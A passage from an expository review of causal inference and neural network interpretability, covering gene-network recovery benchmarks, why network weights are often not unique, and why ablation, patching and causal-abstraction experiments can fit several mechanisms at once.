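| DCDI | gradient descent on a causal model without loops | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | changes in average activity after a knock-down | 0.80 |
| GIES | a step-by-step search that adds and removes arrows | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | how well genes predict one another | 0.53 |

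Causal methods can recover a gene network, and in these conditions they clearly outperformed a method based on prediction, which often reversed the direction of connections. Most methods did better when the knock-downs were stronger. AVICI and DCDI became competitive only with about 2,800 simulated cells for 10 genes and 4,400 for 40 genes.

Larger networks and measurement noise removed most of the advantage. With 40 genes, in a network where a few genes regulate many others, GIES scored only 0.30. DCDI did not finish within 48 hours on networks of more than 50 genes. When Sprengel and Velten added realistic measurement noise, GIES still did well on 10 genes (precision 0.75, recall 0.92), but Mean Difference performed best on 40 genes.

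The limit on size may be the easiest to overcome. *PACER* (Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues, 2026) describes a causal method that handles thousands of variables and matches or exceeds the best existing methods on large knock-down benchmarks. The method still assumes no hidden common causes and no loops, but genes often regulate each other in loops.

The causal methods did not perform as well on real melanoma cells. Sprengel and Velten ran the methods that could handle all 221 genes and compared the resulting networks. No two networks had more than 4.8% of their combined arrows in common, so at most one of them can be close to the truth. Mean Difference again tended to score highest. It estimates total effects, because a knock-down is an intervention. So if A activates B and B activates C, it also draws an arrow from A to C, even though A does not act on C directly.

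## Whether a network's weights are unique

Comparing fitted weights with true connections makes sense only if the fitted weights are unique, and often they are not. Different weights can give the same predictions, sometimes on the available data and sometimes on every possible input. The size of a single weight, and occasionally its sign, may then depend only on how the computer happened to fit the model. Markov equivalence was a similar problem for the direction of arrows, but here the arrows stay the same and the weights vary.

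### Two identical inputs

Suppose that doctors always prescribe two drugs together in equal doses, and that recovery rises by 2 for each unit of the pair. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the records perfectly:

| Weights on the two drugs | Apparent effect of the second drug | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | helps | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | does nothing | 4 | 2 |
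| (5, −3) | harms | 34 | 8 |

If every patient in the records took the drugs in the same proportion, statisticians call the doses *collinear*. More records of the same kind would not separate the drugs' effects. Someone would have to find patients who took the drugs in different proportions, or treat patients that way.

Software usually returns an answer anyway, because analysts add a penalty on large weights to the squared error, which is called *regularisation*. *Ridge* regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the *lasso* penalises the sum of their absolute values. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves that ridge gives identical inputs equal weights. In the drug example, both weights are slightly below 1 because the penalty also shrinks them. The lasso has no unique solution in this example, since its penalty is the same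 for (1, 1), (2, 0) and every other non-negative split of the same total. This can also happen when the inputs are not exact copies. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that the lasso solution is almost never unique when the inputs eligible for non-zero weights are linearly dependent.

Both penalties exclude (5, −3) only because its weights are large, and nothing in the records contradicts it. If these were the true effects, a doctor who trusted the ridge weights and gave the second drug alone would expect an improvement of 1 per unit but see a decline of 3.

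Without a penalty on the weights, their starting values determine which solution training reaches. Gradient descent moves the weights of two identical inputs by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. If the best fit requires the two weights to sum to 2, training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and training from (4, −4) ends at (5, −3).

Inputs in real data are more often near copies of each other than exact copies. The data then determine the weights, but only weakly. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each estimated weight is about 50 times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated.

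### Rescaling, sign flips and reordering

The three models of the two drugs are different functions that happen to agree on the records. Once a network has hidden units, different weights can also produce exactly the same function. Take a *ReLU* unit, which outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. Let its incoming weight be 2, its bias (the constant in the sum) 1, and its outgoing weight 3. Then

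3 × max(0, 2x + 1) = 1.5 × max(0, 4x + 2)

for every x. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, give the general rule: multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, divide its outgoing weights by the same number, and the function stays the same. The size of one weight next to a ReLU unit therefore means little by itself. Its sign is safer, because the multiplier has to be positive.

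With tanh units the sign can change too. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z),

3 × tanh(2x + 1) = −3 × tanh(−2x − 1)

In the first version x excites the hidden unit, and in the second x inhibits it. The unit's output has also changed sign, as if someone had relabelled a thermometer to measure cold instead of heat.

Finally, one can reorder the units of a hidden layer without changing the network's output, as long as each unit keeps its own weights. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) points out that reordering works for any type of unit, whereas rescaling and sign flips depend on the type. A layer of 10 tanh units has 10! orders and 2¹⁰ combinations of signs, so it has about 3.7 billion equivalent versions. "The weight from unit 3 to unit 7" therefore doesn't refer to the same thing in two separately trained networks until someone matches their units.

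### Changes of basis in transformers

A transformer's residual stream holds a long list of numbers at each position in the text. *SliceGPT* (2024) describes how to rotate this list without changing the model's results: apply the rotation to the weights that write to the stream, and undo it in the weights that read from it. In two dimensions, suppose that one unit writes along the direction (1, 0) and a later unit reads along (0.6, 0.8). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives:

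| Version | Writing weights | Reading weights | Products | Sum of products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0 | 0.6 |
| Rotated | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.14, 0.99 | −0.1, 0.7 | 0.6 |

One reading weight has changed from positive to negative, but the first unit's influence on the second is still 0.6. The virtual weights that Ameisen and colleagues compute between features are sums of this kind, so rotation does not change them.

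How much a network's weights can change without affecting its output depends on the architecture. Rotating the coordinates freely requires first absorbing the normalisation step's gains, which rescale each coordinate, into the neighbouring weights. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that, for the type of normalisation in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, one can still reorder the coordinates and flip their signs if the gains stay where they are. For example, coordinate 17 of one model can be minus coordinate 203 of an equivalent model. Sweeney made such changes to four language models and used an attribution method to list the ten most important coordinates before and after. The two lists did not overlap until Sweeney translated the coordinates back, and then all ten matched.

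Rotating the hidden units inside a feed-forward layer generally changes the network's output, because each unit passes through its own non-linear function. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) warns against claiming too much symmetry for this reason.

Even where rotation is possible, trained models do not look randomly rotated. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why individual coordinates stand out although they have no special mathematical role. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a popular version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. If this is right, the training rule determines the coordinates much as ridge determines the solution (1, 1).

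### What every version has in common

Rescaled, flipped, reordered and rotated networks all compute the same function, so their predictions change in the same way with each input. In the ReLU example, the slope at x = 1 is 6 in both versions, which is also the product of the weights along the path from input to output (2 × 3 = 4 × 1.5 = 6). The product is also 6 in the tanh example, where (−2) × (−3) = 6.

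*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) uses this to represent a network as a list with one entry per path, which rescaling leaves unchanged. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) proves a converse, that two networks with equal path products can differ only by rescaling, except in cases where certain products are zero. Rotation changes the individual path products, as the table above shows, and preserves only their sum.

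Slopes with respect to quantities inside the network are less secure. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports an experiment on the language model Qwen3.5-9B that doubled the residual stream from layer 20 onwards and compensated elsewhere. The outputs changed only by rounding error, but the average slope of the final internal vector with respect to the one at layer 19 doubled. (The compensation needs a multiplier that ordinary transformers lack, so the altered network has a slightly different architecture.)

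Collinearity is worse, because the data then don't determine even the slopes with respect to the inputs. The slope for the second drug is 1, 0 or −3, depending on which of the three models the analyst has.

### When the function determines the weights

For tanh networks with any number of layers, there is a precise theorem by Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. Suppose someone knows the network's output for every possible input. This knowledge determines the number of layers, the number of units in each and all the weights, up to sign flips and reordering, provided that:

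- no weight or bias is zero;
- the biases within each layer differ in absolute value;
- the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit is never a fraction whose denominator is at most 100 times the number of units in the layer.

Weights drawn at random from a continuous range meet these conditions with probability 1. The proof extends the network's output to complex-valued inputs and recovers the weights from the pattern of the extended function's singularities.

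The conditions exclude duplicate units because two hidden units with the same incoming weights and bias always have the same output. Only the sum of their outgoing weights then affects the network's function, so (1, 1) works as well as (5, −3). Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, agrees that such redundancy is vanishingly rare among random weights, but notes that training does not pick weights at random and may favour networks whose function could be computed with fewer units. Farrugia-Roberts also proves that, for a redundant tanh network with one hidden layer, the weights can be changed continuously from any equivalent version to any other without changing the function.

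ReLU networks have further ambiguities. Consider

max(0, max(0, −x) + w × max(0, x))

The network ReLU(w · ReLU(x)) gives the same output for w = −1 and w = −5. When x is positive, the outer unit is off, and when x is negative, w multiplies zero. Grigsby and colleagues call such cases hidden symmetries. They prove that if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, a substantial set of weight settings has none. Their experiments on untrained networks suggest that hidden symmetries become more likely with depth and less likely as the layers and the input get wider together. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which each pair of consecutive layers has identifiable weights but the whole network does not, so checking a network layer by layer is not enough to rule out hidden symmetries.

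*Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (October 2026) proves that if a network's units apply a typical polynomial of high enough degree, the function the network computes determines its weights, up to reordering of the units, exactly when no unit is inactive or redundant.

The weights of an attention layer are not unique. Each attention head scores pairs of positions using the product of its *query* and *key* weights, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the scores unchanged. According to a theorem in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026), two attention layers that compute the same function can differ only in the order of their heads and in invertible changes of basis within each head. The theorem requires weight matrices of full rank and a different query–key product for every head. The rotary position encodings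 in many current models restrict the changes of basis further. In a head with 128 dimensions, they reduce the adjustable numbers in the query–key change of basis from 128² = 16,384 to 128.

### Equal test scores, different models

These theorems assume that someone knows the output for every input. Training data cover only some inputs, so different functions can fit them well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind.

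A simple epidemic model has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and only this difference can be estimated from the case counts. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. If a government then cuts contacts, and therefore β, by two-thirds, the model predicts that infections will shrink by about 3% a day with the first pair of values and grow by about 3% a day with the second.

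D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in the neural networks of the time. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random *seed*, which sets the starting weights, among other things. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a model's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on these. They also trained the language model BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did well at this task, but they differed in how closely their gender associations for occupations matched the real share of women in those jobs, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

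Near-collinear inputs had a similar effect in genetics. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure, each with a different choice among closely correlated genetic variants. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on other people. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

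Underspecification differs from confounding. When training runs disagree on a weight, that is good evidence that the data do not determine it, but runs can also agree on a confounded weight, as they would on −0.5 in the one-input dose model.

### Training runs since 2025

Recent language models' overall scores are mostly stable across training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing 5, with different starting weights and data orders, and found largely stable performance. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

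Finer details vary more. Across the same three seeds, the estimated effect on grammar of a first stage of training on artificial languages ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that such a stage could speed up learning in some runs of an identical setup and slow it down in others. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that different runs assign to each next token. These probabilities became more similar early in training, then diverged. They later slowly converged again in the larger models, but not in the smaller ones. They differed most for rare words and for content words such as nouns.

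Separate runs might still produce the same network in different coordinates. Researchers test this by averaging the weights of two models, which normally fails if the coordinates differ. For example, averaging a tanh unit that has weights of 2 and 3 with its flipped version, −2 and −3, gives weights of zero, so the unit does nothing. Sweeney averaged two fine-tuned descendants of one Qwen model and got 91% accuracy on a news-sorting task. Reordering and flipping the coordinates of one descendant, which doesn't change what it computes, cut the averaged model's accuracy to 27%. Realigning the coordinates before averaging restored it to 91%.

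The evidence is mixed on whether independently trained models learn the same weights. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) searched for rotations and other function-preserving changes that would align two models. After alignment, they could blend language models of 160 million parameters with almost no loss in prediction, and models with billions of parameters with a small loss. But two models can blend well without computing the same function. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that runs from different seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, although it finds that the rotation aligns their activity and not their weights. Sweeney compared Qwen2-0.5B with its separately trained successor Qwen2.5-0.5B and found that only 28 of 896 coordinates had a consistent partner, and 10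 of those had the opposite sign.

### The definite weights of one network

A particular trained network has definite weights, so the existence of other networks that compute the same function doesn't refute the claim that each weight is a cause inside the fitted model. In one ReLU network, raising a hidden unit's output by 1 raises the prediction by 3. In a rescaled network that computes the same function, the unit's output is always twice as large, and raising it by 1 raises the prediction by 1.5. These effects are consistent because a change of 1 in the rescaled unit's output corresponds to a change of 0.5 in the original's.

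Sweeney found that networks fine-tuned or further trained from an original keep between 96% and 100% of its coordinates in place, so a finding about one coordinate of the original can often carry over to them.

The size of a weight does not measure its importance, since rescaling can make almost any weight next to a ReLU unit the largest in its layer without changing the network's output. Even when the weights are fixed, there may be more than one account of how the network works, because researchers can find several circuits for the same behaviour in a single network.

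The reply does not support claims about the world. If the model's weights for the two drugs are 5 and −3, the −3 is a real cause of the prediction, but the patients' records are equally consistent with a weight of +1 for that drug.

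## What interventions on a trained network establish

The weights of a trained network determine how each unit affects the next, but people usually want to claim more, for instance that a particular circuit is how the network performs a task. They support such claims by changing activations inside the network and observing the output. The results often fit more than one mechanism, even when every unit can be intervened on.

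### Ablation and patching

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activity. The new value may be zero, the component's average activity over many inputs, or its activity on another input (*resampling*).

In *activation patching*, researchers choose the new value more deliberately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the corrupted run uses a version without the information that matters. The third run repeats one of these with one component's activity copied from the other, and everything downstream is recomputed. Copying a corrupted value into the clean run, called *noising*, tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Copying a clean value into the corrupted run, called *denoising*, tests whether it is sufficient.

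The two tests can give opposite answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny network in which two units, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Compare it with a network whose output is 1 only if both are 1, and let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input 0:

| Output rule | Noising: clean run with A set to 0 | Denoising: corrupted run with A set to 1 |
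| --- | --- | --- |
| Y = A or B | Y stays 1, so A is not necessary | Y becomes 1, so A is sufficient |
| Y = A and B | Y becomes 0, so A is necessary | Y stays 0, so A is not sufficient |

Both networks compute Y = X, so they can be told apart only by examining their internals. An experimenter who ran only one of the tests would get an incomplete account of how they work.

### Redundant routes

In the "or" network, ablating either A or B alone to zero doesn't change the output, whatever X is. Only ablating both switches it off. An experimenter who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the two together. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce the effect. A is still a direct cause of Y by Woodward's test, since changing A changes Y when B is held at 0. A null result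 from ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component's weights have no effect.

Language models contain redundancy of this kind. Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for *indirect-object identification*, the task of completing sentences such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to" with "Ann". When the team ablated the main heads, backup heads took over. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation elsewhere and named it the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that regrew its heads.

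The Hydra effect differs from the "or" network because a backup head increases its contribution only after the ablation, whereas B does the same thing whether or not A works. Autonomy still holds, since only the backup head's inputs have changed. But the experimenter measures the total effect, which includes the compensation, and may easily mistake it for the ablated head's direct effect.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

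Identifying a circuit shows where in the network a task gets done, but not what algorithm the circuit carries out. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. It requires a mapping that assigns each variable in the algorithm to a group of units, and each value of the variable to particular activities of those units. When a researcher sets a variable to some value and sets the matching units to an activity that stands for that value, the algorithm and the network must give matching outputs.

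The usual test is an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on a *source* input and records the activity of the chosen units. She then runs it on a *base* input, but overwrites those units with the recorded values. She does the same in the algorithm and compares the outputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the share of all base–source pairs on which the two outputs agree.

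We can test the algorithm "copy X into M, then output M" on the "or" network. If M corresponds to A alone, the algorithm's output matches the network's on three of the four pairs of base and source inputs, so the accuracy is 0.75. When the base is 1 and the source is 0, the algorithm outputs 0, but the network outputs 1 because B is still 1. If M corresponds to A and B together, the accuracy is 1. A second algorithm, "copy X into M₁ and M₂, then output 1 if either is 1", also has an accuracy of 1 when M₁ corresponds to A and M₂ to B. These two explanations don't conflict, since the first is a coarser version of the second.

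Mappings may also use combinations of activities, so a patch can affect the output through a route that the network never uses. For example, a unit u might be +1 or −1 depending on some concept but have no weight to the output, while a unit v has a weight of 1 to the output but is always 0. Copying either unit's value from one run to another doesn't change the output. But copying only the sum u + v from a run where u = 1 into a run where u = −1, while keeping the difference u − v the same, gives u = 0 and v = 1, so the output rises by 1. In normal use the concept must reach the output by some other route, if at all, but the patch makes it look as though u + v carries it there. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions.

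### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether these criteria leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough to check the candidates exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

One way to interpret a trained network is to find a circuit first and then work out what its neurons compute. In one study, researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

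The other approach starts with the algorithm. One search took two candidate formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. After discarding mappings that merely extended another, it found 159, including some for each formula. A second search, in another XOR network of the same size, tested all 56 formulas that a network of that depth could implement, and four passed.

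A hand-made XOR network shows where the multiplicity of interpretations comes from. Call the inputs a and b, and let

h₁ = a + b
h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Here h₂ is an AND gate. Because h₁ has three possible values, reading it as a gate requires choosing a cutoff. A cutoff between 0 and 1 makes it OR, and a cutoff between 1 and 2 makes it AND. Only OR works in this network, since with AND the first two rows would have the same hidden values but need different outputs. In the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, more than one cutoff often worked. In one circuit, the same neuron could be read as either NAND (not both) or NOR (neither).

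The output gate is ambiguous for another reason. It could be computing "h₁ and not h₂" or "exactly one of h₁ and h₂", because the two rules differ only when OR is 0 and AND is 1, which never occurs. An experimenter could force this combination by setting h₁ to 0 and h₂ to 1. The output would be −2, which is closer to 0 than to 1 and so favours "h₁ and not h₂", though the network never produces −2 by itself.

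Some of the 45,543 interpretations therefore differ only in situations that never arise, so the total overstates the problem. But NAND and NOR give different outputs on ordinary inputs. Interchange interventions, which force unusual combinations, still left two formulas and 159 mappings.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network. Preferring the simplest explanation did not reduce the candidates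 to one either.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so an explanation has to match the network on only four cases. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model learns far more tasks, so it may have fewer explanations. However, they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Those last layers were still tiny, with three units each before the output.

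### Groups of neurons in pretrained language models

The company Goodfire reported in 2026 that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons in such a group are needed and whether other neurons would work equally well. A group of 12 neurons has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

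Yavuz tested models on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 selected neurons with their activity when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character?"). In 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (in this example, "Simba") to the correct one ("Scar"). Doing the same to random neurons never had this effect. The smallest subsets that flipped the answer had between one and eight of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each flipped the answer.

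The neurons seem to act like votes. The subsets are not backup routes like A and B in the "or" network, because patching one backup route would leave the other to keep the answer at "Scar". Suppose the model prefers "Scar" by 3.5 points and patching any of the 12 neurons takes away 1 point. Patching any four then flips the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the model prefers "Scar" by 6.5 points, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven out of 12 must overlap. Yavuz found roughly this pattern, with separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases where the model's preference was weak and in 4 of 13 where it was strong, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. The effects of single neurons also added up fairly well. Whether a group of neurons seems irreplaceable can depend on how strongly the model preferred its answer before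 patching.

These findings concern only the 12 neurons Yavuz selected, and other neurons might have the same effect. Yavuz also judged the separate subsets by the model's scores for the two answers, without checking the text the model would write.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how much the replacement value matters. The model Qwen3-0.6B chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activity with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because they were about equally active on every question, like the constant b in a weighted sum. The neurons are a cause of the model's preference for "Paris", since the preference weakens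 when they are set to zero, but the experiment gives no evidence that they contain information about Paris.

### Whether many circuits can be one mechanism

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, different circuits do not necessarily mean different mechanisms. They gave models a copying task in which the opening words of a random sequence appeared again after it, and the model had to produce the word that had come next the first time. They varied only how common the words were. To find the circuits, they used ACDC, an automated method that tests the connections between a model's components and removes those that can be resampled with little effect on the output. They obtained 75 circuits, one for each combination of five Pythia models, five frequency conditions (four bands and one mix) and three repetitions.

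The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three extractions from the same frequency band. Yet a circuit was about as accurate on the words from another extraction as on its own. Even connections that appeared in only one condition, and so seemed specialized for, say, rare words, helped in the other conditions. Adding them to the connections that all conditions shared raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on the one they came from.

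In every model but the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The connections shared by all five include most of a known copying mechanism. In this mechanism, some heads mark each word with the word before it, and later *induction heads* use the marks to find the earlier passage and copy what came next. Interchange interventions, which moved internal activity from a prompt in one frequency band to a prompt in another, gave consistent results. The output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, again in all but the smallest model.

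A result like this could also mean that the tests can't detect real differences. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, in which one cue called for copying and another for a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC selects more or less arbitrarily from a family of interchangeable circuits. This weakens the argument from the 85 XOR circuits, which may be partial views of one redundant network, as {A} and {B} are of the "or" network. It doesn't address the hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit. The experiments also don't cover differences between positions in the text or between features inside one component.

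The same study also found a flaw in how most studies test a circuit. They keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search discarded. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the connections shared by all conditions by 85 percentage points. A claim that particular connections produce a behavior therefore requires testing those connections alone.

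Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a criterion for whether two circuits are the same mechanism. Two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test for equivalence, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether internal activity is any more similar within one model's variants than between the two models. On indirect-object identification, the average score was 0.73 or higher within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them, in line with earlier studies that had found different circuits in the two families. The test needs a circuit to start from, so any doubts about that circuit also apply to the result.

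### Claims that experiments can settle

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the claim that some set of at most k heads in a circuit suffices from the claim that no smaller set does. A set suffices if replacing its heads' outputs with their outputs on a second prompt makes the model prefer that prompt's answer in, for example, more than 90% of cases. The first claim is quite easy to establish because finding one such set proves it, while the second requires ruling out every smaller set.

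He and colleagues tested 223 claims of the first kind in seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, using a procedure with at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. The procedure certified 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Ruling out each head individually took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. In six of 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of result together determined the exact number of heads. Three related models recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed two heads to do so and the other two needed three.

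Uniqueness can sometimes be proved as well. He et al. examined GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from each other only in their random seed. For indirect-object identification, GPT-2 small needed three heads, while in each of the other five models exactly one pair of the 144 heads sufficed. Méloux et al. almost never got a unique result, but they asked a broader question. The result from He et al. concerns whole attention heads, a 90% threshold and 2,048 pairs of prompts, and it doesn't show what the two heads compute.

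The usual practice of testing a circuit on a fixed batch of prompts is much less reliable. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, a test with 100 prompts still accepted it 38% of the time.

### Random-network controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found "active" regions in the salmon's brain, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining networks need a similar check, in which researchers run the same method on untrained networks with random weights and see whether it still produces an explanation.

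If B random networks go through the analysis, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper applies this control to *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activity. Probes could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than chance using any layer of the language model BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The random copies do well because much of the information is already in the words, and random layers preserve it. In a third test, probes read the location of places from the model Pythia-160m. Probes on the last layers of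 the trained model beat those on the random versions, so the control doesn't reject every result.

These experiments concern probes, which involve no intervention. For circuits and causal abstraction, the paper relies on other people's results, including a 2025 proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that causal abstraction methods can, in general, find explanations in random networks. A sufficiently flexible mapping can do much of the computation that is then attributed to the network.

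A control can rule out only explanations that involve the factor it varies. Yavuz's 12 neurons for capital cities easily outperformed random neurons, and only the comparison with other questions showed that they were nearly constant. Similarly, if a circuit outperforms every random network, its performance is partly due to training, but if 85 circuits all pass this test, it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

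### Three remedies applied to one claim

Researchers disagree about what to do. Their proposals are easiest to compare on the claim that "these attention heads are *the* mechanism by which GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object".

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to match each claim to the level of Pearl's hierarchy that their evidence supports. Patching shows that changing these heads changes the model's answers, on average, over the tested prompts, which is a claim about interventions. Calling the heads "the mechanism" also suggests that they are necessary and that no other components could take their place. Joshi and colleagues class necessity as a counterfactual question, namely whether the answer to a particular prompt would have been different without these heads.

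Unlike a doctor with a patient, an experimenter can rerun the same prompt without the heads, so the step from interventions to counterfactuals is easy as long as she says what she holds fixed. It is harder when the claim is about a concept such as honesty, because nobody is sure which activities to change. If the model has backup heads, the experimenter will sometimes find that it would have said the same thing. Whether other heads could do the same job is a different kind of question, which cannot be answered by moving up the causal hierarchy. Joshi and colleagues treat it as a separate gap in the evidence.

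A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". The study often counted these as making a counterfactual claim, but many authors may intend them more loosely.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to list the assumptions that would make their causal claims follow, to test at least one, and to say what changes if an assumption fails. They apply this to the same GPT-2 circuit. Its discoverers would have had to state three assumptions:

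- the circuit includes every route by which the model does the task;
- patching does not activate parallel routes;
- the chosen measure, the difference between the model's scores for the two names, captures the behaviour.

Lin and Liu would require tests of the first two assumptions. Their proposal seems the most useful one for this claim because it directly addresses the backup heads and Makelov's illusions. It is also more practical here than in economics, where the idea comes from, since anyone with the network can test the assumptions. Lin and Liu admit, though, that such sections could become a formality.

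Lin and Liu's evidence that the field needs the rule is weaker than it looks. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. A separate check of ten papers searched the main texts and also found none, but Lin and Liu picked those papers by hand and only one person coded them.

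Pragmatists would ask whether an explanation helps people predict and control the model, without claiming that it is the only one. Joshi and colleagues cite Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025), who would judge interpretability work by its success on test tasks chosen to stand in for a real goal. On this view, it is enough that three heads of GPT-2 small can switch its answer from one name to the other in over 90% of cases, even if other sets of heads can do so too. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to new situations, which it may not do if the evidence fits several internal explanations.

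In the "or" network, the circuit {A} predicts the output for every input, and so does {B}. But someone who relied on {A} to switch the output off by setting A to 0 would fail. Pragmatists who care about control must therefore specify the interventions whose effects an explanation has to predict correctly, which reintroduces many of the requirements of the other two proposals.

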